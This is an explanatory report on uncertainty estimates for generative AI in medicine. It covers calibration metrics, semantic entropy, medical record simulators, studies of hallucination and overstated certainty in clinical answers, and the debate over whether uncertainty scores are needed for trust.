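# Uncertainty estimates for generative AI in medicine: what they can and cannot guarantee

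## What it means for a clinical AI system to be uncertain

Generative AI models produce text or records by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. In medicine they answer clinicians' questions, draft notes and reports, and simulate what may happen to a patient. Their output reads equally well whether it is right or wrong. Uncertainty quantification refers to methods that indicate how doubtful an output is, which they can do with a confidence score such as "85%", a set of alternative diagnoses, or a withheld answer. Many of these methods were developed for models that compute a probability for each label in a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and choose from that list, but free text has no such list.

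### Three kinds of model

OpenEvidence is a platform that uses AI to answer clinicians' questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, reports that 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States sent it 270 million queries in two and a half years. About half the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least equipped to notice a mistake in a fluent answer.

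Other models start from an image. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes Janus-Pro-CXR, which writes a report from a chest X-ray and a brief patient history. A radiologist then pastes the draft into the hospital's reporting software and edits it. The steps before pasting take about three seconds in total.

A record simulator generates medical events rather than prose. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the health-records company Epic built under the name Comet and now calls Curiosity. Epic trained it on the records of 118 million patients, converted into tokens, which are short codes for events such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result or the passage of time. Given a patient's record up to today, the model generates a next event, appends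 it, and repeats until it has produced one possible future. It then returns to today's record and generates another. The share of these futures that contain a stroke is the patient's estimated risk of stroke. *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that twenty healthcare organisations were working to validate Curiosity in August 2026. Epic plans to release it inside its records software in March 2027.

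### Why generated text carries no error bar

A language model does compute probabilities. At each step it assigns one to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t} P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability that it will write that exact string, which is a poor stand-in for the probability that the answer is true. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of recommending half the usual dose, and ten equally likely ways of phrasing the recommendation. Each phrasing then has a probability of only 8%, so no single phrasing's probability reflects the 80%. Longer answers also score lower. If every word has a probability of 0.95, a ten-word answer scores about 60% and a hundred-word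 answer about 0.6%, even though the longer one may contain nothing more doubtful. Most of the words that determine the score are there for grammar, and the part that could hurt a patient may be a single digit.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, so differences in phrasing alone do not count as uncertainty. But even if 80% of the answers agree in meaning, that figure only describes what the model tends to generate, which depends on its training text. A model that has thoroughly learned an outdated recommendation will reproduce it with high probability. Asking the model how sure it is does not solve this problem by itself, because a reply of "90% sure" is also generated text.

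*The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) points out that small changes in settings or in the phrasing of a question can also change the answer. Someone who reads only one answer does not see this variation.

Record simulators are a partial exception. Their tokens stand for medical events, so the probability they assign to the next token concerns an event rather than wording. It is still the model's probability, and researchers have to check whether it matches what happens to patients.

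### Doubt about the patient, the output and the error rate

People use "uncertainty" for three different things, which can be illustrated with an X-ray report drafted by an AI system. The first is doubt about the patient's case. The film itself may be ambiguous, so that two competent radiologists read it differently, and this doubt doesn't depend on the software. The second is doubt about whether a particular draft is correct. The third is doubt about the system's overall error rate, which covers both what share of its drafts are wrong in a given hospital and how precisely anyone knows that share.

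A model can misread a clear film, and it can draft a correct report on an unclear one by describing the finding as indeterminate. A known error rate also does not identify which reports are wrong. In one large study summarised in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted AI-written chest X-ray reports in 70.5% of 8,580 ratings, against 73.3% for reports by radiologists. A hospital can use such figures to compare the two sources, but a radiologist cannot use them to determine whether a particular AI draft is acceptable.

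Evidence about the error rate is also limited. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies and found that nine had examined a language model integrated into real clinical work. The rest used benchmarks, past records or simulated workflows, so their error rates describe those settings.

For doubt in the case and doubt about the output there is a recent vocabulary. Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, propose a framework with five levels:

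1. Clinical uncertainty: what is ambiguous about the patient, with or without AI.
2. Computational uncertainty: where doubt arises inside the system, from the input data through the prediction to the text that a language model writes about it.
3. Contextual linkage: what the computational doubt means for this patient at this stage of care.
4. Clinical response: what to do about it, for example order a test, wait and reassess, or hand the decision to a person.
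5. Human outcome: an informed decision by the clinician.

Level 1 is doubt in the case, and level 2 is doubt about the output. The upper levels connect these doubts to action, because the same number can call for different responses. Zikos and colleagues imagine a recommendation with a 20% uncertainty bound. In low-stakes triage the system might proceed, but in cancer surgery it should defer to a clinician. If the 20% comes from one missing blood test, it makes sense to request the test. The framework has no separate level for the overall error rate, which enters only indirectly, because each hospital is supposed to set its thresholds using its own records.

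The missing blood test creates *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks when someone supplies the missing information. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, so more information does not reduce it. Zikos and colleagues illustrate both with an invented patient, aged 65, who has type 2 diabetes and kidney disease and arrives in hospital mildly confused. The system computes a high probability of raised blood sugar, but nobody has uploaded the readings from the patient's glucose monitor, and a metabolic panel is missing. This uncertainty is epistemic, so the system withholds its recommendation and requests the data. Once the results are in, it tries to predict exactly how the patient's blood sugar will respond to an adjusted insulin dose, and the prediction varies widely. The framework treats this remaining variation as aleatoric and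 advises against further tests. Atf and colleagues give the spread of cancer cells and flare-ups of multiple sclerosis as other examples of aleatoric uncertainty.

*Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (Fan, 2025) adds *distributional* uncertainty, which arises when a patient differs markedly from those in the training data. More information about that patient may not resolve it, because the system has not been trained on similar patients. A doctor faces a similar problem when the published trials enrolled nobody like the patient being treated.

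The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful but less firm than the terms suggest, because what counts as chance depends on which tests are available. CURE-AI's rule attributes uncertainty to biological variation if no input is missing and the factors driving the prediction are stable. But a system can detect that an input is missing only if its designers included that input. If they left out the decisive test, the rule could mislabel a gap in knowledge as biological variation and discourage the clinician from looking further. Zikos and colleagues offer the framework as a blueprint and have not tested it with clinicians or patient records.

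### How to measure a confidence score

Suppose a system attaches a confidence score $p_i$ between 0 and 1 to each answer, and an expert marks the answer right ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$). Two properties of the score matter. *Discrimination* is how reliably the score is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *Calibration* is how closely the score matches the observed share of right answers. For example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be right.

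The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means the score ranks no better than a coin.

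For calibration, the *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence. In each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ answers, it compares the average stated confidence $\bar{p}_b$ with the share that were right, $\bar{y}_b$, and then averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

The *Brier score* skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each score and the outcome. Lower is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it:

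$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here are ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, with scores from three methods. The expected calibration error (ECE) uses bins of width 0.1.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
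| 5 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | yes | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | no | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 8 | no | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | no | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | no | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **ECE** | | 0.345 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier** | | 0.336 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

Score A ranks the answers perfectly, with every wrong answer below every right one. But its average is 94.5%, so a clinician who took it at face value would expect nine or ten of the ten answers to be right, when only six are. Score B has no calibration error, because it is 60% for every answer and 60% of the answers are right, but it can't help a clinician decide which answers to check. Score C is calibrated and ranks the answers moderately well.

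Which system is best depends on the use. The Brier score ranks A last, but A is the best choice for a reviewer who has time to check four answers, because its four lowest scores belong to the four errors. A is also easier to repair. Given enough marked answers, a developer can fit a function that maps A's scores to the observed frequencies of correct answers, and a strictly increasing function preserves the ranking. No such function can help B separate correct answers from errors, because B gives every answer the same score.

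Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, show this kind of repair on a model that simulates patient records. The model's 80% intervals are ranges meant to contain a patient's later measurement in 80% of cases, but for forecasts 72 hours ahead they contained it in only 65.5%. Recalibrating on separate validation data raised this to 81.4% without changing the underlying model.

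Ten answers can illustrate these measures but are far too few to estimate them. Imagine a system whose answers each have a 60% chance of being right and which always states 60%. In a sample of ten, five or seven could easily be right, and either result gives an apparent calibration error of 0.10. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, the apparent error is about 0.12, although the true error is zero. Calibration error can't be negative, so chance can only raise it above zero here. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) addresses this bias for prediction models in general. Narrower bins make the bias worse because each bin holds fewer cases. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026), a work on evaluating artificial patient records, uses 20 bins, which would be far too many for a few dozen expert-marked answers.

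### Testing the record simulators

Record simulators illustrate the difference between ranking and calibration because they predict risks that a clinician might act on. AUROC measures how well those predictions rank patients who had an event above patients who did not, while calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match how often the event occurred.

If 60 of 100 simulated futures for a patient include a return to hospital, the model reports a 60% risk. In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah write that this is a frequency among simulations, which need not match the frequency among real patients. They ask developers to show that when the model predicts a 30% risk of an event, the event happens to 30% of the patients given that prediction. They also want separate results for rare and common events, a count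 of the simulated timelines that the model fails to finish, audits for administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes, and tests on quite different populations without retraining.

The calibration results published so far are mostly good. Waxler and colleagues found that predicted numbers of office, emergency and hospital visits over a year matched observed frequencies well, and that calibration error fell as the models grew. In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026), simulated seven-day risks for eight hospital events, including death and transfusion, also tracked observed frequencies closely. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* reports both discrimination and calibration for 3,000 adults discharged from emergency departments. Curiosity reached an AUROC of 0.83 for predicting a return within 30 days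 that ended in admission, compared with 0.70 for a conventional machine-learning model. Across 45 steps in the patients' simulated paths, the median gap between predicted and observed probability was 1.3 percentage points, which matters much more for a 2% risk than for a 40% risk.

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated within subgroups. If it predicts 30% for everyone, and the true figure is 20% in one half of the patients and 40% in the other, it is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong for every patient. Waxler and colleagues did not examine calibration within subpopulations. Their abdominal-pain patients were absent from Curiosity's training data but came from the same national network of records, so the study did not test the model on a different population. The evaluation of Delphi-2M, a simulator trained on 0.4 million British volunteers, comes closer. *Learning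 the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports a test on 1.9 million Danes with no change to the model.

When risk is estimated as the share of simulated futures that contain an event, rare events are easily missed, however good the model is. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient at ten times the average risk of an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. The chance that none of 100 simulated futures contains the event is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, so this patient will usually get a risk of zero, as the average patient does. Solo and colleagues propose using the probabilities that the model already computes during simulation. One of their methods, REACH, keeps the event out of the simulated future, records at each step the probability $p_t$ that it would have come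 next, and combines these as $1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$. A single timeline then yields a graded risk instead of a yes or no. They prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the risk implied by the model, so REACH makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the model's errors about the disease.

### Guarantee, warning and safeguard

In this report, a *guarantee* is a mathematical statement that something will hold at a stated rate if certain assumptions are true. Conformal prediction offers one such guarantee. It uses labelled past cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. A statistical upper bound on a system's error rate is another. Both apply to many cases taken together, and neither gives the probability that the answer for a particular patient is correct.

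A *warning* is information about possible error that leaves any action to the reader. A confidence score of 55% beside a draft report is a warning, even if a busy radiologist signs the draft anyway.

A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the rate or severity of harm to patients. Suppose the hospital's software holds every draft with a confidence score below 60% until a second radiologist has read the film. The hold is a safeguard if fewer patients then go home with untreated pneumonia, but it only delays the report if the second radiologist tends to approve whatever the draft contains.

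## The argument that trustworthy clinical AI needs uncertainty estimates

Since 2019, several groups of researchers have argued that clinicians should not trust an AI system that gives no indication of how doubtful its output is. Applied to generative models, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative models will sometimes be wrong about things that matter to patients.
2. A reader cannot tell from the text which outputs are wrong.
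3. An uncertainty estimate can tell, at least some of the time.
4. Someone will act on the estimate, for example by checking the doubtful answers.
5. So clinicians need uncertainty estimates in order to trust these models.

If the first four statements are true, an estimate is useful, but it may not be necessary, because something else might do the same job. A clinician could check each answer against the patient's record, or a hospital could restrict the system to one task with a known and acceptable error rate. The conclusion follows only if no such alternative is good enough, and much of the disagreement is about that unstated premise. Only experiments can settle the separate questions of whether estimates detect errors and whether people act on them.

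### From nuclear stewardship to language models

Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov (2019), scientists at American government laboratories, made an early version of the argument in *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making*. They called for a formal discipline of uncertainty quantification in medical AI, like the one used in looking after nuclear weapons. Supercomputer simulations have replaced physical tests of those weapons, so the people responsible for them must decide how far to rely on simulations they cannot check that way. Begoli told Oak Ridge National Laboratory in an interview that without such a discipline, it would be impossible to trust AI for widespread clinical decisions.

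Begoli used the term broadly to cover how well a system performs and how sensitive it is to particular datasets, and compared it to the exams and years of training that physicians go through. That is closer to certifying a system than to scoring each of its answers. According to Begoli, the main obstacle is that no theory predicts what a trained network should do in the way that physicists' equations predict how a nuclear process should behave.

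Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, focused on individual predictions and wanted medical models to be able to output "I don't know" and pass the patient to a human expert. To show what a single risk estimate leaves out, they retrained a simple heart disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of one dataset. Two patients had similar estimated risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across the retrained models was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. Kompa and colleagues would gather more information about the patient with the more variable estimate before making a decision. They also pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

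In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (2023), Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that a clinician who knows only that a system is accurate on average cannot reliably answer a patient who asks, "Are you sure?" They add that average accuracy can also decline. COVID-19 changed the relationships between clinical variables, and automated sepsis alerts then produced so many false alarms that some hospitals switched them off. A follow-up, *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), extends the concern from individuals to groups of people about whom an accurate model may be highly uncertain.

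These works mainly covered models that choose a label or compute a risk. Atf and colleagues extended the argument to language models in 2025, calling the ability to measure and communicate uncertainty a cornerstone of their safe use in healthcare. They also want designers to accept some ambiguity in a model's answers, because medical knowledge is provisional. In the same year, *Position: Ophthalmology as a Lens for Trustworthy GenAI in Europe* added a regulatory reason. Developers of AI for eye care in Europe face both medical-device law and the EU's AI Act, and the paper proposes that confidence estimates and detecting unfamiliar inputs could help them meet the demands for transparency and reliability.

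Over these six years the request changed. A good validation study would supply much of what Begoli asked for in 2019, but it would not tell a patient how certain the answer in their own case is.

### How often the models are wrong

The first premise is easy to defend because it requires only that errors continue to occur. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks and counted any misleading medical content as a hallucination. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median model specialised in medicine. Most of the specialised models came from an earlier generation, so the gap doesn't show that medical training does harm. The best model exceeded 97% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

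Even a 3% error rate would mean about eight million faulty answers across the 270 million queries sent to OpenEvidence. The 3% comes from benchmark tasks, so OpenEvidence's actual error rate may be higher or lower.

Errors also concentrate in certain tasks. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 invented cases in stages, from the first symptoms to treatment, and ran each case three times. Medical students scored the 16,254 responses against an answer key. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. But the models often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis, which involves listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms before the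 test results are in.

The 80% figure reflects strict scoring. A response passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that found four of five possible conditions failed. On a more lenient measure of accuracy, the gap between final and differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" while clinicians keep several possibilities open. But a model could also fail by listing too many conditions, and no clinicians took the test. The models might have done better with web search and the optional reasoning settings, which the researchers had switched off.

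In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study of prenatal diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on questions that required matching facts. On questions based on a patient's history and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. Better models will presumably narrow such gaps, but the argument for uncertainty estimates holds unless the remaining errors become too rare or too minor to matter.

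### Whether a reader can see the errors

False statements in medical answers can be hard to spot because they often use the right vocabulary and fit the sentences around them. Omissions are even harder to spot because there is no wrong text to notice. Both problems appear in a study by Kim and colleagues, in which seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked the hallucinations in five models' answers about 20 case reports from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. One patient had weak legs, bruises and two teeth that had fallen out. One annotator objected that GPT-4o's timeline of the illness left out a gastric bypass operation six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another criticised how the timeline handled two visits to the doctor, and a third found test and examination results in the wrong places.

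All three annotators could compare the timeline with the original case, but they noticed different faults. Across the exercise, agreement between annotators averaged 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for its clinical risk, on an index where 1 means complete agreement. A clinician who saw only the timeline could not have known that an operation was missing.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed people who work in medicine and research. Of the 70 who completed the survey, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, and most of the others were researchers or data analysts. Respondents evidently noticed errors, but this doesn't clearly count against the second premise, because they described cross-checking other sources and consulting colleagues rather than relying on the text alone. A survey also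 can't measure how many errors nobody noticed.

Text can mislead even when its content is correct. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 59 recommendations from four European bowel guidelines. Guideline panels grade each recommendation as strong or weak. A weak one leaves room for the patient's preferences or reflects thin evidence, so a doctor should treat it as an option. The researchers wrote a short case for each recommendation and asked GPT-5 what to do. Three experts then judged the content of the answers separately from the firmness of the wording.

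| | Content matched the guideline | Wording matched its certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 recommendations | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| 44 strong recommendations | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| 15 weak recommendations | 93.3% | 33.3% |

For the weak recommendations, GPT-5 gave the right content in 14 of 15 cases but suitably cautious wording in only five. Readers of the other ten answers would have had little reason to suspect that the guideline panel was unsure. The sample is small, the experts knew how strong each recommendation was, and GPT-5 answered each question only once, so the exact figures could easily change.

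This result supports the second premise but also complicates the argument. A confidence score for whether the content is correct could be justifiably high for all 14 of those answers without showing that the recommendation is weak. The reader lacks the panel's grade, which is already published. Maida and colleagues fixed most of the problem without measuring the model's uncertainty. When they changed the prompt to ask GPT-5 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, the wording was appropriate in 94.9% of answers.

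None of these studies tested the second premise directly, by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong answers and asking them to identify the wrong ones from the text alone. Their success would probably depend on what they already know. Kim and colleagues expect specialists to catch subtle errors that others miss, so the premise is most plausible when clinicians ask about fields outside their own, as they often do on OpenEvidence.

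### Trust without a score for each patient

Doctors already trust many things that come without an uncertainty estimate for the individual patient. An antibiotic cures a certain share of infections of a given kind, but the prescription doesn't include the chance that it will cure this patient. The doctor relies on trials, follows the patient's progress and changes the drug if it fails.

In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) compare a narrow image classifier to a validated diagnostic test. Their example classifier detects pneumonia on chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of patients who have pneumonia, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of those who do not. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the classifier flags 95 of them and 90 of the other 900, so a flagged patient has a $95/(95+90)$,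 or 51%, chance of having pneumonia. If 400 of the 1,000 have it, the chance is 86%. The doctor can therefore calculate a usable probability even though the classifier outputs only "yes" or "no".

Some statisticians object to adding an uncertainty estimate to a probability. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, attribute this objection to Kattan and Gerds but disagree with it. The objection is that a 30% risk of dying within five years already expresses uncertainty, since nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30 in 100 who die, so a range around that number may be a needless complication. Practice also varies. Of two widely known calculators that predict outcomes after a traumatic brain injury, CRASH gives a range around each risk, while IMPACT gives only the risk.

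A hospital can also limit what a system does. Rao and colleagues recommend that clinicians supervise language models and use them for specific tasks that involve little uncertainty, and they do not ask for confidence scores. A score would add very little to a tool that copies blood results into a referral letter and links each value to the laboratory record, because a clinician can check every value in seconds.

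### What defenders can reply

A single pair of error rates can describe a blood test, which is used to answer one question. A general language model can be asked almost anything, and its reliability depends heavily on the question, so an average over all its uses may describe none of them well. For example, the models in Rao and colleagues' study were far better at final diagnosis than at differential diagnosis, and GPT-5's wording was appropriate for most strong recommendations but few weak ones.

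Even a narrow system can give very different patients the same figure. In the pneumonia example, every flagged patient gets 51%, whether the X-ray is typical or unlike anything in the training data. Toma and Yusupov mention classifiers whose specificity fell sharply when researchers tested them on children's wrists, because growing bones look different on an X-ray. They therefore recommend alerts for patients who differ greatly from the training population. Laboratories already do something similar when they flag or reject samples in which red blood cells have burst, because the cells release potassium and make the potassium result falsely high. The analogy with laboratory tests therefore helps the objectors less than it first appears to.

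Riley and colleagues show that a risk given as a single percentage can hide how little evidence supports it. They built two models to predict death after a heart attack, one with data from 40,830 patients and the other with data from only 500. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a 24% risk, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw the 24% without the interval might take it much too seriously.

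Their other example shows that accounting for uncertainty can reverse a decision. A man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The standard formula gives 5.1%, so he should have the biopsy, but averaging over the model's uncertainty lowers the estimate to 4.7%, so he should not. This reversal has limited practical importance, because the man's threshold implies that he regards the two options as almost equally good at a risk so close to 5%. The heart-attack example is the better argument, since 8% and 58% could call for quite different care.

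Checking an output by hand also has limits. A clinician can follow a link to verify a statement in a summary, but has to read the whole record to find something the summary left out, such as a gastric bypass. The summary was supposed to save that work. If an uncertainty estimate could identify which summaries were likely to be faulty, the clinician could spend that time on those. Maximin Lange of King's College London, interviewed in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), wants the system to be responsible for showing its uncertainty, because a busy clinician finds it hard to keep second-guessing a tool that sounds certain.

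On balance, the argument that uncertainty estimates are necessary is convincing for systems that answer open-ended questions, vary in reliability from one question to the next, and produce output that takes a long time to check. It is weak for a narrow tool with stable error rates or one whose output a clinician can verify at a glance. Even where the argument is convincing, clinicians need some indication of which answers to doubt, but it does not have to be a number. For example, Lange and colleagues designed a framework called BODHI that makes models more likely to ask for missing information. It raised how often one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another from zero to about 74%, although they have so far tested it only on written cases.

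### Necessary for trust, sufficient for safety

The argument that trustworthy clinical AI needs uncertainty estimates makes sense only if "trust" means having good reason to rely on a system. If it means only that people do rely on it, uncertainty estimates are unnecessary. Managed Healthcare Executive cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of US physicians used AI, for tasks such as keeping up with the literature and writing discharge notes. They did so before researchers had settled how to measure its uncertainty.

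Whether estimates would make patients safe is a further question, and the works that call for them promise different things:

| Work | What clinical AI needs | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Begoli and colleagues | A formal discipline of uncertainty quantification | Physicians' trust and fewer misdiagnoses |
| Kompa and colleagues | The ability to output "I don't know" | Better care, trust, and protection against unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks |
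| Banerji and colleagues | A measure of uncertainty for each patient | Better-informed decisions, and confidence for clinicians and patients |
| Riley and colleagues | A measure of uncertainty for each risk estimate, though not always shown to patients | A fuller basis for judging a model and discussing its results |
| Atf and colleagues | Reliable communication of uncertainty by language models | Safer use and greater trust |
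| *Position: Ophthalmology as a Lens for Trustworthy GenAI in Europe* | No strict requirement | Easier compliance with European rules, and clinical trust |

None of them claims that an uncertainty estimate is enough for safety. Kompa and colleagues come closest, because they argue that a model must be able to say "I don't know" to be used safely and also predict that models with this ability will improve care. That prediction depends partly on a well-calibrated model reporting high uncertainty on data outside the range of its training. Lange and colleagues, however, saw language models make fluent recommendations for patients in contexts that the training had not covered, with the same confidence scores as for textbook cases. A clinician who trusted such a score would be worse off than one who had no score and knew to be careful.

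Uncertainty estimates may also fail to increase trust. Atf and colleagues expect them to make users trust a system more, but they also cite research in which explanations of an AI system's output reinforced users' existing scepticism. If an estimate makes clinicians trust a poor system less, it is working as intended.

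## Agreement among a model's own answers and what it misses

If a clinician asks a language model the same question ten times and gets three incompatible answers, at least two of those answers are wrong. Several methods turn such disagreement into a confidence score. They don't require cases marked by experts, and the simplest use only the model's answers, so a hospital can apply those to a commercial system. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

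### How semantic entropy works

The best-known of these methods is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to detect "confabulations", their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

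The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, usually ten. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and it has to be high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. An entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, compares them. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other.
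3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A more elaborate version weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it, but the simple count performs about as well.

Suppose a clinician asks which drug reverses the blood thinner dabigatran. The right answer is idarucizumab. Ten invented answers split like this:

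| Meaning of the answer | Answers | $p_k$ | $-p_k \ln p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idarucizumab | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Andexanet alfa, which reverses a different class of blood thinners | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Vitamin K, which reverses warfarin | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | | **0.90** |

With ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0, when they all agree, to 2.30, when they all differ. The score applies to the question rather than to any single answer, so a clinician who received "idarucizumab" would see the same warning as one who received "vitamin K".

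The entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. If two of the six right answers added the dose, 5 g, a strict entailment model would separate them from the other four, because "idarucizumab, 5 g" implies "idarucizumab" but not the reverse. The groups would then contain 4, 2, 3 and 1 answers, and the entropy would rise to 1.28, even though the answers would disagree no more about the drug than before. Farquhar and colleagues report the same fault on a question about the launch of a television service, where some answers gave the full date and others only the year.

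A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, for example when medical guidance has changed. Until December 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended treating uncomplicated gonorrhoea with 250 mg of ceftriaxone plus azithromycin. It then switched to 500 mg of ceftriaxone alone for most adults. Suppose a model has learned mainly from older text and gives the old regimen all ten times. All the answers fall into one group, so $p_1 = 1$ and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, the lowest possible score. A system that flags high entropy would miss this error, though it would flag the dabigatran question, where the most common answer was right.

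This is a confident error, which semantic entropy is not expected to catch. The semantic entropy paper states that the method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad, for instance because the training data contained a common misconception. The method did well on the errors it does target. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it reached an average AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets a better score than a wrong one) of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. These results are dated, since the models were early versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral.

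A discharge summary contains many statements, each of which may be right or wrong independently of the others. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into single claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. They then average the entropy across each claim's questions. They tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. At two questions per claim, a summary with 50 claims would need 300 extra answers.

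### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage requires much less computation. It takes at most one extra prompt, works with any model and gives a result that a clinician can read without explanation. In a related method, P(true), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next word, so the method works only if the provider makes those probabilities available. In the 2024 experiments, P(true) had an average AUROC of 0.70.

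Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and gave all 2,000 to six models. Each model chose an answer and then, in a second prompt, rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the specialties.

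| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

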